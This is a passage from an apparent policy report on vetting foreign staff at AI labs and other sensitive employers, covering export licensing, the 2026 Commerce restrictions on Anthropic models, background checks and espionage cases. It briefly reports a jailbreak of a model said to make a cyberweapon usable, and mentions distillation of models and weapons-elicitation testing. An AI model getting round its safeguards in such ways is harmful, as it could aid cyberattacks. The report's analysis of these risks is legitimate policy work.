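The rule does not cover green-card holders, refugees or asylees, because the statute's definition of "foreign person" excludes them. This makes sense if the worry is that a visitor will take what she learns home, since a green-card holder has settled in the US and a refugee has fled the country in question. The rule is more generous than the select-agent law, whose nationality bar exempts only green-card holders. An employer could show controlled technology to an Iranian as soon as he won asylum. Temporary protected status does not bring this exemption, so Raquel Molina, the Boston cabin cleaner, would be a foreign person under the rule.

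Whether a company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign worker can depend on his ties to a foreign employer as well as on his country. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face extra export restrictions. In one BIS example, an American company hires an Indian who used to work for a listed organization. The company needs a licence only for technology that would require one for India. If he is on sabbatical from the listed organization, the company must apply for a licence even for technology that it could otherwise share with Indians, because BIS treats sharing technology with him as sharing it with that organization.

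### Applying for one employee

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. A company with ten Chinese engineers on visas who all need the same controlled technology must submit ten applications.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity papers | Current passport, visa and work authorization |
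| Letter of explanation | Where the person will work, which controlled technology she will see, what she will do with it, what the company hopes to gain, and whether something comparable is available abroad |
| Résumé | Place of birth, all foreign citizenships and permanent residencies, education, jobs and the skills learned in them, publications, and any military service, including compulsory service |
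| Technology control plan | How the company will keep the technology from people who lack permission to see it |

The employer applying for the licence must explain any gap in the foreign employee's education or employment. BIS also asks about ties to the United States, such as family or property, and warns that "for research purposes" is too vague a description of the employee's work. The form requires a dollar value for the export, but the employer can enter one dollar.

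The file that officials use to judge the risk includes the employee's birthplace, although birthplace doesn't determine whether the company needs a licence. The résumé in that file covers more of the employee's life than the three-year employment check at nuclear plants.

BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people or be put to unauthorized uses, and if the company accepts the licence conditions. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. During the review, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

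Once the licence is approved, the employee must certify in writing that she understands it and won't pass the technology on without getting any permission required. The company must report once a year whether her job or immigration status has changed. If she leaves, the company must report that too, along with her reason and next employer if it knows them. The licence is valid only while her visa and permission to work are. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the licence.

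Export licensing combines parts of several vetting programs. The employee's country determines whether the company must apply, as with a nationality bar, but officials then assess the employee individually. The licence also relies on the employer to report changes, as the port card for restricted visa holders does. Unlike the card, the licence covers specified technology, so a company may never need to apply for a foreign engineer if it can offer useful work that doesn't involve that technology.

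### What a technology control plan contains

A technology control plan sets out which staff may reach controlled technology and how the company will keep everyone else away from it. BIS looks for six elements:

- a commitment from management to follow export law
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- a way for the company to check its own compliance

At a chip company, physical security might mean a locked laboratory, and information security might mean a folder that only named engineers can open. These measures work best when the company knows where its controlled technology is, but an AI model can produce technical information that nobody had stored in a file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a test of whether a model can help with chemical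 weapons, for example, might release controlled information to the tester. Personnel screening can also be stricter for jobs with more dangerous access.

BIS already lets some foreign offices screen employees instead of getting a licence. Suppose an American company's British subsidiary may lawfully receive a controlled technology. The subsidiary can share it with a regular employee from China without a separate licence if it meets several conditions. One option is to have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The subsidiary must keep the screening records for at least five years and have effective procedures against diversion.

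Under the regulation, nationality alone does not prohibit access in these cases, but an employee with substantive contacts counts as a diversion risk unless BIS decides otherwise. The exemption covers releases by organizations outside the US, so a Chinese engineer with the same background and job in California, on an H-1B visa, might need an individual licence however carefully his employer had screened him. It is hard to see a security reason for trusting the London office's screening more than the California office's.

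### Stricter rules for arms

The State Department separately controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules also exempt green-card holders, refugees and asylees, but they differ in which countries they count. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the US is an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where they hold permanent residency.

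The engineer in Seattle would therefore count as both Canadian and Iranian, even if she gave up her Iranian citizenship. A Chinese scientist who became a Canadian citizen twenty years ago would also still count as Chinese. The arms rules count every citizenship a person has held, perhaps because a government may keep some influence over its former citizens, but they don't account for how weak that influence has become.

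The State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security. An AI lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain dual-use technology or arms data, so it may need to keep Chinese staff on visas out of tests that try to elicit information about weapons. That would be a much narrower restriction than barring them from the lab's models.

### Nuclear technology and plant access

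The Energy Department controls how companies share civil nuclear technology under 10 CFR Part 810. Companies can share most of it with nationals of "generally authorized" countries without applying for specific authorization. The department added Thailand to this list in May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026). The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, which revised the rule, kept Russia, India and China among the countries for which companies need specific authorization.

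An engineer from a country that isn't on the list can still see nuclear technology at an American power plant if she has passed the plant's own vetting. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* sets four conditions:

1. She works lawfully in the US for an American employer, as an employee or contractor.
2. She signs an agreement to keep the technology confidential.
3. She has unescorted access to an NRC-licensed facility, under that agency's rules.
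4. Her employer makes the required reports to the Energy Department.

A Chinese engineer who meets these conditions doesn't need the department's specific approval, except for sensitive nuclear technology and some other kinds of assistance. A colleague who designs reactors in an office with no NRC licence can't use this exemption, even if he is equally trustworthy.

The exemption in Section 810.6 depends only on whether the worker has unescorted access under NRC rules, so the Energy Department relies on the plant operator's judgment. If the NRC adopts its proposal to loosen plant vetting, that judgment may become less thorough, which could make it easier to get nuclear technology as well as to enter the plant unescorted.

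### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

Export controls on AI had mostly covered computer chips before June 2026. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. The published regulation still contained the text on weights in April 2026.

Administration officials had also discussed barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models. Just Security, citing The Information, says industry objections kept the idea out of an AI executive order the president signed in early June.

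On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any export of either model. According to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the requirement applied to every destination and to any "foreign person" wherever located, and it expressly covered deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

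This was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company privately and immediately. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere and applied to products that had never faced export restrictions.

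Anthropic told the public that evening that it had to suspend access for "any foreign national," including its own employees. Lutnick's term, "foreign person," covers fewer individuals, because it leaves out people with green cards, refugee status or asylum. A Chinese citizen with a green card would not have needed a licence to use either model. The legal term also covers foreign companies and governments, which Anthropic's wording does not.

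BIS often writes "foreign national" when it means "foreign person," so Anthropic's choice of words is understandable. But an employer that took the phrase literally would deny access to staff whom export law treats much like citizens, and could violate anti-discrimination law.

Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its employees on visas lost access too. A company can sort its staff far more easily than its customers because it has to check each new hire's right to work. But it would still need to record which employees have a green card, refugee status or asylum to apply the export definition correctly.

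### Mythos first, then Fable

Anthropic's engineers and government officials negotiated for the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to its own "foreign national employees," or to approved organizations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved.

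The exemption depended on a person's employer rather than nationality, so a Chinese engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, while a British engineer at an unlisted company could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so employees at outside companies could lose their access.

He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days Anthropic needed a licence to give its foreign staff Fable 5 but not the more powerful Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes more sense if officials were worried mainly about the public rather than employees, since Fable 5 was the model that Anthropic had released widely.

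On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Miller reports that Anthropic agreed to restore Fable 5 with new filters that block more cybersecurity tasks, and to give the government access to future models before their release. None of the publicly announced commitments concerned vetting foreign employees.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the 2018 export law, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an export-control expert who said Commerce had never used this power. The second power lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as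 China and Russia.

The concern behind the letter was apparently a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also said, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

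Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known software flaws that other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. Commerce could therefore cut off every foreign person in the world without the multi-department review that a company must go through to show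 one Chinese engineer a controlled process.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Requiring a licence for British and Japanese users is harder to justify on that basis. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would fail because Chinese intelligence officers would pose as customers from somewhere else. That argument is reasonable for customers whom Anthropic knows only through an account and a credit card, but much weaker for employees, whose identities and work histories the company can check.

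### Is using a model an export?

The main legal objection is that a person who uses an AI model over the internet doesn't receive the model. She gets answers to her questions, but the weights stay on the company's servers and she never sees the source code. If such use isn't a release, Commerce had no power under the deemed-export rule to stop foreigners in the US from using Fable 5.

BIS's past practice supports this objection. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June. The House apparently saw a gap in the law too. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. There would be little need for the bill if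 BIS already had that authority.

Commerce could respond that someone with enough access can copy much of what a model does by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code. That is difficult but possible, and the possibility has not led BIS to treat object code as a deemed export. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models through distillation, and Commerce could cite this as evidence that the risk is more than theoretical.

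Rozenshtein, a law professor, raises another possibility, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so it would count as released. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with weapons, so this theory fits a control on particular answers better than a ban on using the model.

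Harvard Law Review also suggests Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. That argument seems less promising, because Anthropic had made the models widely available to use but had not published them.

These arguments help a lab's employees less than its customers. Some employees work directly with weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review concedes that access to weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export controls, but notes that controlling them would affect almost exclusively staff without citizenship or green cards, since ordinary users never receive the weights. Such a control might even lock out the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

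A court could therefore have barred Commerce from restricting remote users but still let it restrict what foreign researchers see inside the lab. To restrict those researchers, Commerce would still have to show that the weights were properly subject to export controls, but it would not have to explain how typing a question amounts to an export.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software using Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers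 under the export law.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not decide whether access to a model is a release. The case was also about customers, so a win for Legion might not have settled much for employees.

At the July hearing, Kessler still cited the June executive order as the framework for releasing advanced models. The order asks developers to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler expected more rules to follow, but also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. Developers could reasonably question how voluntary the process is. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the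 government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control for models above a stated technical threshold, using its existing category for newly restricted items. Labs could then work out which foreign employees would need licences and apply before a project began. When BIS restricts a model by private letter, a researcher may lose access halfway through the work.

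## What background checks learn about people from abroad

Every check described so far relies partly on records, most of them American. Such checks work fairly well for someone who has spent her whole life in Ohio, but much less well for a software engineer who grew up in Nairobi, studied in London and moved to San Francisco two years ago, because most of her life happened in places where American agencies and employers keep no files.

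### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show about the engineer | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprint files | Arrests and convictions reported by US police and courts, plus some prints from foreign partners | A fraud conviction in Kenya |
| US credit records | Debts and late payments since she first borrowed in the US | A loan she never repaid in London |
| Employment and education records | Jobs and degrees that an employer or university will confirm | Jobs at firms that have closed, or the real reason she left one |
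| Terrorism watchlists | A match with someone whom US agencies suspect of terrorism | Spying, theft, and suspects nobody has reported |
| Visa files | Her fingerprints, past jobs, travel and relatives, and her answers to a consular officer | Anything she hid that the government didn't already know |
| Foreign police certificates | Convictions that the issuing country chooses to report | Crimes committed in other countries |

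Unlike the other sources, fingerprints don't depend on names, so they can reveal that someone dealt with the US authorities earlier under another identity. Watchlists are more international because foreign governments contribute to them, but they cover suspected terrorists, and an engineer who copies files for a rival company has no reason to be on one. The FBI and the intelligence agencies keep separate files on suspected spies. The FBI's search for the select-agent program covers some of that information, but a private employer can't request that search.

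The visa file is probably the most complete US record of a newcomer's earlier life. Consular officers can send cases involving sensitive technology to Washington for further review. But federal law makes visa records confidential, so an AI lab that hires an engineer from abroad learns little more than that the government let her in.

Foreign police records are harder to get. People who apply for a green card through a consulate normally have to provide police certificates from countries where they have lived for a substantial period since turning 16, but people who applied from inside the US generally did not have to. The government's 2026 push to make visa holders apply abroad may produce more foreign police records, though the government would hold them, not the employer.

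An employer can ask an engineer who has lived in Kenya to request her own police certificate from there, but it can't reasonably ask the same of a refugee, because the request might reveal where she lives to the government she fled. Interpol's records can't replace the certificate, since they contain only what member countries choose to share. Some governments have also used Interpol to pursue their opponents, so a match needs checking.

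### A clean result from an empty file

An FBI check that finds nothing is weaker evidence about an engineer from Nairobi than about her colleague from Ohio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of applicants have a serious conviction somewhere, and that the check finds 90% of American convictions but only 10% of foreign ones. Among lifelong US residents who pass, about 1 in 500 would have a hidden conviction. Among newcomers who pass, about 1 in 55 would, only slightly better than the 1 in 50 expected with no check.

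This problem depends on where people have lived, not on their nationality, and the nuclear rule partly reflects that. A Kenyan who came to Ohio at age six has no such gap in her record. The port program mostly accepts such gaps.

It also gives a modest reason to treat green-card holders more favorably than visa holders. Many lived in the US for years before getting the card, so there is more American history to check. But that history mostly covers crime, debt and work, and even a long, clean record doesn't rule out someone later agreeing to help a foreign government.

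### False papers

A government that wants to place a spy in an American company can falsify the records that a background check relies on. It can issue a real passport in a false name, remove a conviction from a police file, or have a state-owned firm confirm a job that never existed. China's education ministry runs the online service that foreign employers use to verify Chinese degrees, so the service is useful against ordinary diploma fraud but offers little protection against fraud by the Chinese state.

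A false identity can also get someone past a nationality rule. In 2023, US prosecutors accused Sergey Cherkasov of being a Russian intelligence officer who had posed as a Brazilian, using genuine Brazilian documents obtained by fraud. He got a US visa and completed a master's degree in Washington under that identity, so a rule barring Russians would not have excluded him.

Applicants can also invent references without a government's help. At the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who applied to a Beijing startup program, prosecutors said he had made up an email address for a Google vice president and listed the vice president as a referee. When the program asked for a phone call, the supposed vice president agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded software that disguises a speaker's voice. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, found it unclear whether the call took place. The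 program accepted Ding. An American lab calling a referee in Beijing could be fooled in the same way.

### Pressure through relatives

A background check can reveal what someone has done, but a foreign government may pressure a worker who has done nothing wrong and has no wish to spy. An obvious way is through relatives in the home country. Officials can threaten a brother's job or offer to allow a visit to a dying parent.

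Yuanjun Tang's case shows how the offer can work. *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US* (Neumeister, 2026) describes Tang as a Tiananmen Square protester who had criticized the Chinese Communist Party for more than three decades and had lived in New York since 2002. According to his lawyer, Tang desperately wanted to see his ailing parents and brother in China, and met a man who thought he could arrange it. The lawyer said Tang realized the man was a spy only after reaching China, where his mother and brother had already died.

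Prosecutors said Tang then passed information on dozens of people to Chinese authorities from at least 2018 to 2023, and let a Chinese handler join an online group of 140 activists. He pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison, but on November 12, 2026, the judge gave him three years' probation.

Tang did not work at a technology company, and his lawyer had good reason to emphasize the family motive. Still, few people would have seemed less likely to help Beijing. Export law exempts refugees, apparently partly because they have fled the country in question, but their parents may still live under its government.

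The risk of coercion also doesn't follow citizenship closely. A naturalized American with a mother in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese visa holder whose whole family lives in Vancouver. The senators who want to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories are right that a records check can't rule out coercion, but their ban would not cover the naturalized American.

### Counting spies by birthplace

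The best-known studies suggest that people with foreign ties are overrepresented among known spies, so nationality might still be a useful warning sign if individual checks reveal little. But these studies don't measure the risk from an AI lab's visa holders.

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, covers 173 people who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, 65% were born in the US and 35% were naturalized, though naturalized citizens were only around 5% of the population. These later spies were also more likely than earlier ones to have foreign connections and to act from divided loyalties.

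These percentages come from only a few dozen people, and the study covers Americans, so it can't show how visa holders compare. Most of the damage involved government secrets, which non-citizens rarely get a chance to steal because they generally can't hold security clearances.

In a broader count for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Alex Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the US from 1990 to 2019 (*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, 2021).

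| Birthplace | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the US | 890 | 60% |
| United States | 583 | 39% |
| Unknown | 12 | 1% |

The 60% figure is far above immigrants' share of the US population, which was about 8% in 1990 and 14% in 2019. But "foreign-born" includes naturalized citizens, whom a rule against non-citizens would not affect. The category of "espionage-related crimes" is also very broad. Mexico is among the five most common foreign birthplaces, which would be surprising in a list of people who stole advanced technology, and companies were the victims in only about 16% of the cases.

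Nowrasteh's 890 people average about 30 a year, from a foreign-born population that grew from roughly 20 million to 45 million. Even when one group offends much more often than another, nearly everyone in both groups can be innocent. If visa holders at an AI lab were ten times as likely as citizens to steal secrets, and 1 citizen in 10,000 did so, 999 of every 1,000 visa holders would still not steal secrets.

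That calculation is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have published a theft rate for AI labs. The rate at labs may be much higher than in the general population, since few immigrants have access to anything a foreign intelligence service wants. One theft of model weights could also do enough damage to justify expensive precautions. But if the concern is that a single theft could be catastrophic, a lab also needs precautions against theft by employees who are citizens.

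### Whom investigators pursue

Counts of known spies depend on where investigators look. In 2020 the FBI's director said that nearly half of the bureau's counterintelligence cases were tied to China (Tseng, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*). That share may reflect how much China spies, but it also means that a Chinese engineer who copies files is more likely to attract attention than a Canadian who does the same.

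In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), legal scholar Andrew Kim examined a sample of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. The share of defendants with Chinese heritage, which he judged by their names, rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% afterwards. About one in five defendants with Chinese heritage was never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Those rates would probably be closer if investigators had been equally cautious about everyone. Names don't show whether a defendant was a visa holder or a third-generation American, so the study doesn't help much with immigration status.

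The Justice Department's "China Initiative," which began under the first Trump administration, brought mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. Even in Ding's case, which led to a conviction, the judge told lawyers in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

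The bias may not explain the whole difference between groups. Foreign governments prefer to recruit people they can reach, and shared language and family make that easier. But they also recruit Americans. In 2019 the US Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees with collecting private information about critics of the Saudi government in exchange for money and other benefits. One, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen, and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen (Fortune, *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed*, 2023). A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

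Naturalization is no guarantee either. Chemistry World's *Biomedical researchers lose US citizenship over trade secrets theft* describes a Chinese-born couple who lost their US citizenship after being convicted of stealing research from the pediatric institution where they worked.

Many people who steal secrets want money or a better job and aren't working with a foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing secrets from Google's self-driving car program, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, though President Trump later pardoned him. A lab that screens only for foreign influence would miss someone like him.

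### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, was born in China and moved to California at 23. By the time Google hired him in May 2019, he had earned a master's degree from the University of Southern California, worked for two American chip companies and bought a townhouse near San Francisco. The Wire China reports that he was in the final stages of getting a green card about a year later, and that he could lose it because of his conviction. He therefore probably had the card when the thefts began, although the date he received it isn't public.

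In May 2022, Ding spoke to the chairman of a Beijing startup that was looking for a chief technology officer. That month he began copying Google's confidential documents about the chips, networks and software it uses to train large AI models, and he eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages to a personal account. While still working for Google, he accepted the startup's job, left it the following spring, and then founded his own company in China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone.

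A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In announcing the indictment, the US Department of Justice described him as a Chinese national living in Newark, California. Prosecutors later added more counts, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole the information for the benefit of China.

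On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions in that verdict because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

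On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

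The evidence fits an ambitious engineer better than a Chinese agent, though the case is often cited as Chinese espionage. He did seek help from the Chinese state. He met officials and a state-owned company, and he applied to a government talent program, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The distinction may not matter much to Google, because a thief who wants to get rich can help a rival country as much as a spy can. But it does matter for vetting, since a search for links to Chinese intelligence might have found nothing.

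### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The case has not gone to trial, and he is presumed innocent.

Abdulrahman Alfozan looked like an ideal hire on paper. *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists degrees or study at MIT and Berkeley and a job at Meta before he joined OpenAI in July 2025. His lawyer told the court that he had a green card and was weeks away from becoming a citizen, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Chinese by the news site 凤凰网 (2026).

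Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from a memo that prosecutors wrote to persuade the judge to keep him in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports these allegations from it:

- Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026.
- The royal repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, and he replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested.
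- He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of parental leave.
- After his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country.

Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build the recorder and encrypt what it captured. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

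Much of this is suspicious, but it is not a crime to know a prince or to want to work in one's home country. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, which Tse compared to a blank check. Five weeks later, Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

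The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on December 3 that they would argue for this at a hearing that afternoon.

### Would any of the rules have stopped them?

The table shows how each rule would have applied to the two men if it had covered their jobs. I assume that Ding had his green card by the time he began stealing, and that Alfozan's lawyer is right about his client's status.

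| Rule | Linwei Ding | Abdulrahman Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Port list of statuses | Passes | Passes |
| Airport check of lawful status | Passes | Passes |
| Nuclear plant's individual judgment | Probably passes when hired | Probably passes when hired |
| Select-agent nationality bar | Passes; China isn't designated | Passes; Saudi Arabia isn't designated |
| Weapons-laboratory ban | Passes because of his green card | Passes; Saudi Arabia isn't on the list |
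| Export-licence rule | Needs no licence | Needs no licence |
| Citizens and nationals only, as for airport screeners | Barred | Barred until he naturalizes |

If Ding was still on a visa in 2022, the weapons-laboratory ban would have kept him out, and Google would have needed a licence to show him any technology controlled for China. The senators' proposed ban on Chinese nationals, which mentions no exemption for green-card holders, might also have covered him. None of these measures would have affected Alfozan, because neither ban covers Saudis and the export-licence rule exempts green-card holders. A citizens-only rule would have excluded both men, along with every honest non-citizen. If Alfozan's lawyer is right, though, that rule would soon have stopped applying to Alfozan.

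A check done at hiring can't detect wrongdoing that begins later. Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google, and his first recorded contact with the recruiter in China came more than a year after he started. A nuclear operator that had called his former employers in 2019 would probably have heard good reports. Alfozan was allegedly already exchanging messages with the Saudi royal in the year OpenAI hired him, so an interviewer who asked about contacts with foreign officials might have learned something. But the nuclear rule doesn't specifically require that question, and an honest answer would have revealed only that he had a well-connected friend.

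The ongoing part of nuclear vetting looks more useful, because everyone with access must report worrying behavior by colleagues. Before one trip to China, Ding gave his badge to his intern and asked her to swipe it so that he would seem to be at the office. She might have reported this if they had worked at a nuclear plant, but she told the court that it was not uncommon for people at Google to swipe badges for one another.

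In early December 2023, Google's security team found that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video while he was secretly in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered the rest only after an outsider tipped it off later that month. FBI agents searched Ding's house the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

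Google's security staff testified that their software records six million uploads and downloads a day, and that Ding had removed the labels the software detects by copying text into a notes app. This made the copying hard to catch, but his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California. Google had both records but failed to compare them, which it could have done without knowing his nationality.

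## What the law allows government and employers to do

The Constitution limits how the federal government may treat non-citizens, but it does not bind a private company acting on its own. Companies must instead obey anti-discrimination laws, so a rule that Congress could lawfully impose may be illegal when an employer adopts it on its own initiative.

### Who in the government makes the rule

Mow Sun Wong, a green-card holder who had been an electrical engineer in China, could not get a job as a federal janitor in San Francisco. The Post Office dismissed another green-card holder, Kae Cheong Lui, after ten days of satisfactory work because Lui was not a citizen. They and three others sued in 1970. The Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring, had kept nearly all non-citizens out of the competitive civil service since 1883.

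In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down a rule that barred non-citizens from most federal civil service jobs, mainly because the Civil Service Commission had made it rather than Congress or the president. They treated the loss of so many possible jobs as a loss of liberty, which the government may not impose without due process. The government's lawyers argued that the rule encouraged people to naturalize and let the president offer federal jobs to another country's citizens in exchange for treaty concessions. But neither aim was part of the Commission's job, which was to run an efficient civil service.

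The lawyers also argued that a single rule was simpler than deciding which jobs needed citizens. The Commission was entitled to consider simplicity, but the justices saw no sign that it had weighed this against the benefit of having more applicants. The Postal Service had already opened most of its jobs to green-card holders without much difficulty.

The Court held that such a serious restriction must come from Congress or the president, or from an agency acting for reasons that properly concern it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that Congress or the president could impose the same bar.

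In 1976, three months after the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule barring non-citizens from most federal jobs, President Ford reimposed the bar by executive order. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his order in *Mow Sun Wong v. Campbell* (1980), reasoning that encouraging naturalization is a proper concern of the president. The plaintiffs' victory in the Supreme Court therefore didn't open the civil service to non-citizens.

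TSA can probably defend its port list under *Hampton*, because port security is its job and it explained its choices publicly. An agency that gave no reasons, or gave reasons unrelated to its responsibilities, would be in a weaker position. The Commerce Department is responsible for export controls, but no court has tested its June letter to Anthropic, since the lawsuit over it ended without a ruling.

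### Lines that Congress may draw

In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), decided the same day as *Hampton*, the Supreme Court unanimously let Congress favor some non-citizens over others. The case concerned a Medicare insurance program for people aged 65 or older. Citizens qualified if they lived in the US, but non-citizens needed a green card and five years of continuous residence. Two of the three plaintiffs were Cuban refugees without green cards, and the third had a green card but hadn't lived in the country long enough.

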